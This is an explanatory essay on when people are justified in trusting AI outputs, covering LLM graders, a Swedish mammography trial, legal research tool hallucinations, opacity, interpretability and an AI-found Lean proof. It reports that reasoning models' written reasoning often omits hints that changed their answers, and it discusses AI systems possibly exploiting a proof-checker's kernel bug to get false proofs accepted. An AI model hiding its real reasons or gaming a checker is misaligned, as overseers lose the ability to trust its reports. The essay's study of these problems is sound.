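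The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had cited were real made Roxanne's mistake of checking a source against itself. Developers risk a less obvious version when they use one language model to mark another's answers, which they often do because people can't mark enough of them. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 percent of its questions right. The model marking it passes every right answer but also 60 percent of the wrong ones, because it learned the same mistakes from the same text. The chatbot's recorded score will be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 92 percent. Marking more answers would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 80 percent.

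People could solve the problem by marking a sample of the answers against an archive. If they find that the grader passes all the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones, then an overall pass rate of 92 percent implies that the share of right answers is (0.92 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The grader still saves a great deal of labour, but the 80 percent figure is only as reliable as the people's marking and the sample's resemblance to the rest of the questions.

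### A strong record: breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, avoided most of these problems. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in a public screening programme to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read either with AI support or by standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

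In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the standard method. In the other, an AI system first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

If the AI had led radiologists to overlook cancers, many of those cancers should have come to light later. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one, in women whose screening found nothing. Doctors make these diagnoses outside the screening, so the measure did not rely on the AI's own judgments.

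| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the detection rates from Sánchez. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, so for the AI group it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The AI cut the number of readings by 44 percent.

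The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading no worse than the standard method if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher. The rate was 0.88 times the standard one (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met that criterion. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although some reports described a 12 percent reduction. The result is compatible with between 0.70 fewer and 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

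None of the three published analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Finding more harmless cancers would also raise sensitivity, so nobody can yet tell how much of the rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 percent benefited the women. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, that its radiologists had moderate to high experience, and that it collected no data on ethnicity.

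The MASAI trial tested only one version of Transpara, its mammogram-reading program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* identifies it as version 1.7 and compares it with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1 percent for the older one. The two versions did equally well on interval cancers, at about 45 percent. The update looks harmless or better, but it took a separate study to find that out.

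At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the record shows how the AI and radiologists performed together. It would not justify a clinic in letting the AI clear women without a radiologist.

The same track record supports some beliefs much better than others, even when AI and radiologists work together. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, the AI-supported screening programme called back 2.2 percent and found cancer in 6.1 per 1,000, so only about 28 percent of the women called back had cancer. A woman who is called back should take the follow-up tests seriously without believing that she has cancer. Fewer than two in 1,000 went on to have an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed between screenings, so a woman who is cleared can be very confident that she doesn't have cancer.

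### A weak record: legal research tools

American lawyers mostly look up cases on Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns, or LexisNexis. Both companies now sell tools that find relevant documents in their databases and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. They promoted this method as a remedy for cases invented by language models, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

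Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they couldn't choose questions to suit the results. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65 percent of the questions and hallucinated on 17 percent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on 33 percent. The margin of error is about five or six points either way, too small to explain either tool's hallucination rate.

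The researchers designed many of the questions to probe known weaknesses, and 22 rested on a false premise. The questions were therefore not a random sample of what lawyers ask, and an ordinary lawyer might see a lower rate.

The tools usually cited real cases but misdescribed them. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that another judge had written. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, and got a plausible answer that misdescribed the case it cited. Such errors are harder to catch than an invented case because the link works. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that tests should examine whether the cited authority supports each claim,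 for the right jurisdiction and date.

The study also set off a dispute about the reference class. Its first version covered a different Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company objected, in a statement that appears in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), that it never intended that product for researching statutes and cases, and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The objection was reasonable, since a tool's failures at a task it wasn't meant for are weak evidence about how well it does its intended task. But AI-Assisted Research had no independent record at that point. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double the Rate of LexisNexis* (2024) reported that Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated on 33 percent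 of the questions.

Both companies have since released newer products. *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (Berman, 2026) advises caution in applying the 2024 results to these products, but also notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer tool, CoCounsel. Errors still happen, then, but one brief is not enough to estimate how often.

The newest follow-up, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested tools from both companies on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US state unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw's tool got 58 percent right and Lexis+ AI got 64 percent, but they erred in opposite directions. When Westlaw's tool reported that a state had a certain provision, it was right only half the time, while Lexis+ AI missed about 70 percent of the provisions that existed. A lawyer who knew only the overall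 scores would not know whether to distrust a tool's "yes" or its "no".

The format of the question also mattered. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 of the questions once as part of a survey of every state and once for three states at a time. It changed its answer to 12 of them, and its accuracy rose from 66 to 83 percent. It gave different answers for seven of eight states when asked whether they exclude National Guard members from unemployment insurance.

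The researchers' answer key came from government attorneys, who spend more than six months a year compiling these laws, but it still had gaps. The researchers also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build, and it scored 83 percent. They then examined all 181 cases in which STARA had found a provision missing from the key. STARA was right in 135 of them, which raised its score to 92 percent. That figure may be too high, because any mistake that STARA and the attorneys shared still counted as correct. The researchers reviewed the commercial tools' extra provisions for only three kinds of question, and found that 5 of Westlaw's 47 and 3 of Lexis's 8 were genuine. Gaps in the key therefore probably explain little of Westlaw's poor score.

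### Stable answers where nobody knows the right one

Afane and colleagues could settle disputed answers by reading the statutes. Many questions people ask chatbots have no such reference, such as whether a manager should give more weight to labour costs or schedule delays when estimating a project's total cost. For choices between two options like this, Vardi and Sedoc proposed a "reliance certificate" in September 2026. A program asks the model variations of the question and records whether the model's recommendation changes.

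| Tier | What the program changes | Rating if the recommendation first flips here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it repeats the question ten times | No warrant |
| 1 | The presentation, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse instead of better | No warrant |
| 2 | The situation, to a narrower one, such as from managers to HR managers | Conditional warrant |
| 3 | The situation, to a broader or neighbouring one, such as employees in general | Basic warrant |

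A recommendation that never flips gets "strong warrant". If a recommendation flips in tier 2, the manager should determine which kind of manager the decision concerns before following it. The flip doesn't necessarily mean the advice was bad.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the certificate on 100 questions with seven models. Depending on the model, between 25 and 81 of the 100 recommendations flipped when the program repeated or reworded the question. Two models stated 100 percent confidence in their recommendations on whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets at a venue with 100 seats or 750 at one with 1,000, and those recommendations then flipped.

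They had already found that higher ratings went with more agreement among people. To test the ratings more directly, they assembled 40 more questions in ten sets of four, with one question in each set for each rating. Experts wrote half the sets, and other experts reviewed the rest. For all six models in this test, the average rating never fell as the experts' intended rating rose, and the trend was statistically significant for five. Individual ratings were less reliable, matching the intended rating for 30 percent of the questions with the weakest model and 60 percent with the best.

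The experts had also named the better option in 30 of the 40 questions. On these questions, every model recommendation that earned more than "no warrant" agreed with the experts. This is the best evidence that stable recommendations tend to be good. But even 30 checks without an error would rule out only error rates above about 10 percent, and each model had fewer than 30 because some of its recommendations earned no warrant.

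A stable recommendation can still be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc accept that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything it recommends. Westlaw's tool came close to this in the legal tests. It answered "yes" to all 24 of the repeated questions in both formats, and seven of the answers were wrong. Rewording a question so that the right answer becomes "no", as tier 1 does, might expose a tool that always answers "yes", but it would not expose one that consistently applies the wrong law.

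Agreement among people doesn't settle such cases either, since people sometimes split on a question with a clear answer. On one of the 100 questions, whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, the 22 people who answered split 14 to 8.

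## Whether the mechanism has to be understood

A tester can count a chatbot's right answers without knowing how it produced them. That makes a track record easy to compile, but the record can't be used to tell when the questions have changed in a way that affects accuracy. Some philosophers therefore think that no one is justified in believing a system's outputs unless someone understands how it reaches them.

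### What makes a process opaque

Most later writers use the definition of epistemic opacity from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result.

Opacity is therefore relative to a person. A payroll program may be opaque to the staff it pays and transparent to the programmer who wrote it. The word "every" also makes the definition very easy to satisfy. Even the kitchen scale is opaque to the cook, so if opacity alone ruled out belief, hardly anyone could believe a scale. It matters more which elements a person doesn't know, and whether anybody else knows them.

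In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency. For the payroll program, functional transparency means knowing the rules it follows, such as deducting 20 percent of pay above a threshold. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. With it, an accountant could discover that March's pay was wrong because someone had typed a salary twice.

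The developers of a language model have only some of this transparency. They wrote the code that multiplies the numbers, and they can record every number in a run. But nobody can derive a rule for when the model names a year and when it declines from its billions of weights. So the developers lack functional transparency, and they can't have structural transparency for rules nobody can state.

Most users know even less, since they also don't know what text the model learned from. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, point out that a chatbot may not feel opaque, because the conversation can flow so easily that users stop noticing the tool. Some then trust it more than they should.

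### Why Duede thinks AI needs a new kind of justification

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) asks what justifies scientists in relying on deep learning (neural networks with many layers). He assumes that they can be justified, and argues that none of the familiar kinds of justification explains how.

Duede first considers past success as a reason to trust a model. The record of deep learning in general doesn't help, because nobody has counted the failed attempts to train a model, and that count would be weak evidence about any particular model anyway. There is a better case for trusting a particular model, because developers test it on cases they held back from training. If it does well on a large random sample, they expect it to do well on new cases. Duede objects that the new cases may not resemble the sample. Models with equal scores can behave differently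 in use, and much real data has fat tails, meaning that individually rare events are common in total.

Suppose 100,000 kinds of odd scene each make up one millionth of what a road camera records. Together they account for 10 percent of all scenes. A random test of 10,000 scenes would include about 1,000 odd ones, so it would miss about 99 percent of the kinds.

That matters less if someone only wants to know how often the model is right. A random test includes odd scenes about as often as they occur on the road, so it still gives a fair estimate of the model's overall accuracy. But it cannot show which odd scenes the model gets wrong, how bad the worst mistakes are, or what will happen on a different road. Duede's objection is strongest when people use a model outside its test conditions, which in practice is most of the time.

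Scientists have more than a track record to justify trusting their instruments. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, which frees more electrons until there is enough charge to detect. Duede says such instruments are reliable because a physical process connects them to what they measure. Users don't need to understand this process. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know why their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. They needed only good reason to think a steady process was at work, and tests to find its limits. Duede argues that deep learning models are different because a model's output is a mathematical function of its input, and no law of nature makes that function match the world.

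Other instruments, such as computer simulations, depend on theory. Nobody can check every step when a computer works out how a double pendulum will swing, but mathematicians have justified its methods, and a person could in principle do the same calculations by hand. Scientists also know what calculations a deep learning model performs, but they don't know what principles those calculations carry out, so they can't say when the principles apply.

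That leaves experts. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and others reviewed the proof. According to Duede, these are good reasons only because they indicate that a proof exists and that somebody can evaluate it. He quotes John Hardwig's claim that a chain of appeals to authority must end "with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". Duede is willing to suppose that a model has reasons for its outputs, but nobody can inspect them. Some techniques estimate how an output would change if the input were slightly different, but scientists then have to guess what the model was responding to. An expert, by contrast, can state the evidence and the reasoning.

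So the justification must be of a new kind. Duede says little about it, except that it will probably come from experiments on the models themselves, like those scientists usually perform on the natural world. Durán's computational reliabilism, which uses an assortment of indicators, is one attempt to supply it. A justification isn't weak just because it is new, so someone could accept all of Duede's argument and still believe a well-tested model's outputs.

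### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard that critics of opaque AI want to impose. Aspirin and lithium are two examples. Doctors prescribe lithium without being sure how it steadies people's moods. Evidence that patients did better was enough to justify prescribing both drugs. London also thinks that preferring explainable systems to accurate ones can harm patients, because medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong.

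A case from heart medicine supports him. Doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. In 1991 researchers reported a trial comparing two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs did suppress the beats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo. The doctors had an explanation for why the drugs should prevent deaths, and only the trial showed that they were wrong.

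London still wants people to use an AI system only for the specific tasks on which it has been validated.

Duede could reply that lithium belongs with litmus and the early telescope because it acts on bodies through some steady physical process, and that a diagnostic model doesn't belong with them. London could answer that drugs aren't so steady either. A trial on adults doesn't show what a drug will do to a child, and doctors deal with this by running another trial. The difference seems to be one of degree. Doctors have decent grounds for expecting lithium to act in much the same way on two adults, and weaker grounds for expecting a model to do equally well on X-rays from two hospitals.

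Schmidt and Blatt take a position in between. They accept that people can sometimes rely on a system without an explanation of its results, but they suspect that in many sensitive uses an explanation is morally required. Someone a program identifies as a suspect may be owed a reason even if the program is nearly always right. That is a good argument for explanations, but it isn't about whether the police are justified in believing the program.

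Emily Sullivan argued in a 2022 paper that when scientists use an opaque model to understand a phenomenon, its opacity matters less than link uncertainty, her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. One of her examples is a network that classifies photographs of skin as showing cancer or harmless marks. Dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the link is good. Another network guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its link is poor because there is only weak evidence that faces carry this information. Both networks are opaque, so opacity can't explain the difference between them.

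Simple models can also have poor links to what they model. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation moves pieces around a board by a simple rule, but only evidence about real cities could show that it explains segregation in any of them. For the woman with the family letters, the corresponding evidence would be that records of closures of small stations were among the texts her chatbot learned from or searched. She could have that evidence without knowing anything about neural networks.

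### Where a record runs out

A good track record is enough to justify relying on a system under the conditions that produced the record. Understanding the mechanism becomes useful for judging where the record stops applying. A mercury thermometer may have been right every day for ten years in London. Anyone who knows that it works by the expansion of a liquid, and that mercury freezes at about −39°C, can tell without testing it that it would fail in the coldest Siberian weather.

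In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described how researchers in the 1990s had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a simpler system trained on the same data produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well.

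The rule was correct about the patients in the data, and further testing on patients from the same hospitals would have kept confirming it. It would have failed as soon as a hospital used it to send people with asthma home. The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see, and decided not to use the networks on patients. They could foresee the failure because they could read one of the models and knew how hospitals treat asthma.

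### Why a model invents an answer

Researchers have started to find mechanisms like this inside language models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a copy of the model that was easier to interpret because its parts tended to respond to recognisable things, such as a place or a rhyme. They traced which parts influenced which while the model answered a question, then tested their conclusions by strengthening or suppressing those parts in the original model.

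They found that a pathway leading to "I can't answer that" is active by default, and that the parts of the model that respond to familiar names switch it off. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. Asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up, it declined to answer. When they artificially activated the "known answer" parts, the model said that Michael Batkin plays chess.

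The same thing can happen without interference when a name is familiar but the model doesn't have the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default, so the model produced something plausible.

This gives the woman a more specific warning than "chatbots make things up". The danger should be greatest for half-familiar subjects, such as a village that often appears in print for its church or cricket team but never for its railway. A chatbot might decline a question about an obscure halt but invent a date for this village's station. Her check of twenty stations wouldn't have revealed this unless some were in villages like this one.

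But we can't use the finding to predict whether a particular answer is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues already knew the Karpathy answer was wrong when they explained the error. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that analyzing even a short prompt could take a person several hours.

Automatic detectors are faster, and they show roughly how much prediction is currently possible. Later in 2025, Oscar Obeso and colleagues trained probes that flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On one large open model, the probes had an area under the curve of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A detector with that score might catch 80 percent of inventions while wrongly flagging about 17 percent of sound answers. If 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are inventions, it would flag 80 of them along with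 153 sound answers, so about a third of its warnings would be right. The 767 answers it let through would still include 20 inventions that the user couldn't identify, though that is 2.6 percent, much lower than the original 10 percent.

The "neither" signal that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reported in 2026 raises hopes for better detectors. But even a perfect detector of this kind would detect only when the model has no basis for an answer. It would miss the error of a model that learned the wrong year from a misprinted railway history, because that model has a basis for its answer. A probe is also a trained classifier that users trust because of its record, so the problem of where a record stops applying arises for the probe too.

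### Asking the model for its reasons

It would be much easier to ask the chatbot how it reached its answer. Many models now write out pages of reasoning, which looks like the evidence Duede said an expert can supply and a model can't.

A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned to do the addition separately.

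Another 2025 study, by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested this on models that reason at length before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, so the justifications these two models gave usually left out what had changed their answer. Newer models may do better or worse.

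So if the chatbot tells the woman that the station closed in 1964 during a round of cuts to rural lines, she has learned little about why it said 1964. The explanation may still be useful, because she can look up the cuts. If they happened that year and the village's line was on the list, her belief has good support, whether or not the cuts played any part in producing the answer. Unfaithful reasoning is a problem for someone who wants to judge the model, but it can still support a belief if the person can check that it is sound.

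### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematics provides the most extreme case. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero, and much about the distribution of prime numbers follows from it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) adds that Alpöge published no paper explaining it in ordinary language and that mathematicians find the code almost unreadable.

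A day later the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof, though they hadn't read it either.

Lean separates the search for a proof from the checking of it. An author, human or machine, writes instructions for building a proof. As Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, the system carries out the instructions and produces a complete proof in its formal logic. A small program called the kernel then checks this proof and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by the rules. The check is the same whether the author was a professor or a language model drawing words at random.

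Duede mentions a program that tries to solve a physics problem by guessing, and says that even if it guessed the right solution, nobody would be in a position to know. A checker makes it possible to know. Suppose a system produces a valid proof only once in 1,000 attempts, and the checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a billion. About one in a million accepted proofs will then be invalid. So someone who believes only what the checker accepts will almost never be wrong, even though the system is wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

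A mathematician who now believes the Riemann hypothesis is therefore deferring to the checker, so Claude's mechanism and its record on other problems hardly matter. Unlike Claude, the checker is an instrument that carries out principles scientists understand, and Duede thinks they already know how to justify relying on such instruments. Nobody can follow the checker's run through 17 million lines, but logicians know the rules it applies, and programmers can study the code that applies them. The checker's acceptance also depends on whether the proof is valid, which is the kind of dependence Pritchard said was missing from generative AI.

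### What a reader still has to trust

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean for the "natural numbers" and forget that Lean counts 0 among them. The formal statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

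That mistake would do no harm for long, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 = 0. If someone wanted to prove that a bank's software never lets a balance fall below zero and wrote the balances as natural numbers, they would immediately get a valid proof, but it would not establish whether customers can go overdrawn.

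Sometimes the code accompanying a paper proves a different theorem from the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on results found by AI, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted about 38 whose code doesn't state the main result, and notes that OpenAI never said it did. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries rather than its main result.

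The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that put its statement in Mathlib, where experts had examined it before there was any proof to defend. It says that wherever the zeta function is zero, leaving aside the negative even numbers and the number 1, the real part is one half. By contrast, Buzzard says the statement behind Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of the hardest ones. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If a group on the list were wrongly defined, the real group would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. That is decent evidence, but it wouldn't expose a definition so loose that every group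 satisfied it.

The checker can also be faulty. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. The disproof was written with help from AI, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by a forum user (skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*), the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report. According to their release note, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could have made the kernel accept a proof of anything.

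This matters more for AI than for people, because the figure of one bad proof in a billion assumes that invalid proofs fail at random. A system that developers reward for getting proofs accepted might find the flaw and exploit it. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, says he hasn't yet seen an AI agent do this without being asked (Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*). Still, *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to cheat, and recommends exporting the finished proof and running several independently written checkers on it.

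*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes a similar process. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two tools confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the export, which is plain data and can't run hidden code.

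Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs that they never accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. de Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof. This somewhat resembles the case of Roxanne and her petrol gauge, since one Claude model helped find the theorem, another helped write a checker, and the kernel that people were worried about checked that checker's proof. But Roxanne had only the gauge, whereas here the other checkers came from people with no part in con-leche, and a false proof would have had to get past all of them.

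None of this helps mathematicians understand why the hypothesis is true. They can be nearly certain of the theorem while learning almost nothing about prime numbers from its proof.

### Claims that no program can check

The woman could write "the station closed in 1964" in Lean. No axiom of mathematics settles when a station closed, so to prove the sentence she would have to assume the date or something that implies it. The manual warns that a theorem resting on an added assumption is only as good as the assumption, so the proof would give her no further reason to believe the date.

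For her, the closure notice in the archive serves the same purpose as the kernel. But she has to find the notice, and then she no longer needs the chatbot. A check saves work only when it is easier than producing the answer. A chatbot that links to a scan of the notice makes the check easy, but she still has to open the link and read it. Checking only that the source exists isn't enough, since the legal research tools usually linked to real cases that didn't support the claim.

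Many questions have a part that a program can check and a part that it can't. If a man wants tax relief on his desk, a program could in principle prove that the rules allow it, given certain facts about his job. People would still have to judge whether those facts are true and whether the formal rules match the law. Similarly, if a chatbot writes a program that passes its tests, the user has good evidence about the cases the tests cover and weaker evidence about the rest.

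A second language model can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it isn't a checker like Lean's kernel, because nobody can state the rules by which it accepts an answer. It therefore needs a track record of its own.

The event is a perfect check on a forecast, but it comes too late to help anyone decide. A biopsy may settle a diagnosis, but doctors can't take one from every patient whom a program has cleared. In such cases, a person can draw on the system's record, any known limits on where that record applies, and their own knowledge of the case.

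## Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

A doctor has examined a patient with a cough, and a program has read the patient's chest X-ray. If the program has a better record than the doctor, it is unclear what she should do with her own opinion. Preemption is the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. The total evidence view is that one should weigh the verdict together with those reasons. Philosophers developed both views for human authorities before anyone applied them to AI.

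### Letting the better judge decide

Linda Zagzebski made the best-known case for preemption in a 2012 book, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In her summary in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014), someone is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. Their belief then replaces my own reasons on the question. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver who accepts the law's authority and stops at a red light without weighing the law against being late. She still knows that she is late, but she doesn't treat it as a reason against stopping.

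The main argument for preemption comes from Raz and concerns track records. Suppose the program and the doctor each judge whether patients have pneumonia. The program is right about 90 of every 100 patients and the doctor about 70, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 34 patients, and the program will be right about 27 of those. If the doctor sides with herself in a quarter of the disagreements, and is no better than chance at choosing which, she will be right about 85 patients. If she always follows the program, she will be right about 90.

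Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats had to predict whether a light would flash green or red. When green came up 75 percent of the time, people guessed green about 75 percent of the time, which makes them right on about 62 percent of flashes. The rats always chose green and were right 75 percent of the time.

Weighing another's judgement against a person's own can also bring back the fault that made that person a poor judge. Lackey imagines knowing that she is bad at recognising sexism and that a colleague is good at it. If she weighed the colleague's word against her own impressions, any sexism in those impressions could affect how much weight she gave each.

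### Keeping one's own reasons

Lackey nevertheless rejects preemption. She thinks an expert's word is always one piece of evidence among others, as it is for jurors who hear expert witnesses from both sides.

Lackey first challenges Zagzebski's treatment of a case in which a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski says the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the advice looks absurd only in light of other things the patient knows, and that comparing it with them is already a form of weighing.

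She also thinks the track-record argument proves less than it seems to. Even if people should always end up agreeing with the authority, they could do so by giving its verdict so much weight that it always outweighs their own judgement. Some policies also do better than constant agreement, such as following the authority except when you know it is wrong. Suppose the doctor overrules the program about four patients in 100, because she has noticed something that seems unmistakable, and is right about three of them. Her score rises from 90 to 92. On yes-or-no questions, overruling a source raises your score only if you are right more than half the times you do it.

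A preemptionist can fairly answer that the program was never the doctor's authority on those four patients, since she was the better judge of them. But she can't follow the preemptionist's advice without first looking at her own evidence.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption in a similar way. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. They accept that the layperson should weigh her own observation, but they say that the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain, because looking is at least as good a method as calculating. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, finds this odd, because the astronomer would also lose authority over the question if the layperson looked up and saw the comet, even though the prediction was correct.

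Jäger also reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that if you have a good reason for a belief and then learn that an authority shares it, your reason and the authority's word together support the belief better than the authority's word alone. Under preemption, you would set your reason aside. Preemptionists reply that the authority has probably considered your reason already, so you would be counting it twice. Whether they are right depends on what the authority knew. Jäger gives the example of the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated a route and altitude. His instructor rejected them without explanation and took off. Bocheński followed, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons.

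Jäger holds that people want more from an authority than true beliefs. Good teachers want pupils to see where their own reasoning went wrong, and pupils can't do that if they simply replace their reasoning with the teacher's conclusion. The track-record argument doesn't account for this loss of understanding.

### Lange's rule for AI

Lange applies preemption to AI systems that have proved more reliable than their users in some field. He sees its appeal, since a program for a narrow task doesn't get tired, but he thinks the objections are stronger for AI than for people:

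- Users may assume that a program with an impressive record has already allowed for everything they know. The doctor might forget that the program saw only the X-ray and knows nothing of the patient's history.
- People can often spot a bad human authority by hesitation, contradictions or broken professional rules, and Lange thinks AI lacks such signs. That is too strong for chatbots, which can contradict themselves from one answer to the next.
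- A human expert who gives no explanation still shares a body of medical reasoning with the doctor, so she can often reconstruct the reasons. A bare score gives her nothing to put in place of the reasons she has given up.

He instead proposes deferring by default, and withholding or reconsidering deference on any of four grounds. The examples here apply those grounds to the X-ray program.

| Ground for withholding deference | Example |
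|---|---|
| The claim lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system | Researchers tested the program on adults, and the patient is a child |
| The system shows bias or recurring errors | The program keeps flagging healthy lungs in pictures from one portable machine |
| A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees | An experienced radiologist thinks the same picture is clear |
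| The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider | The patient mentions an old operation that could have left the shadow |

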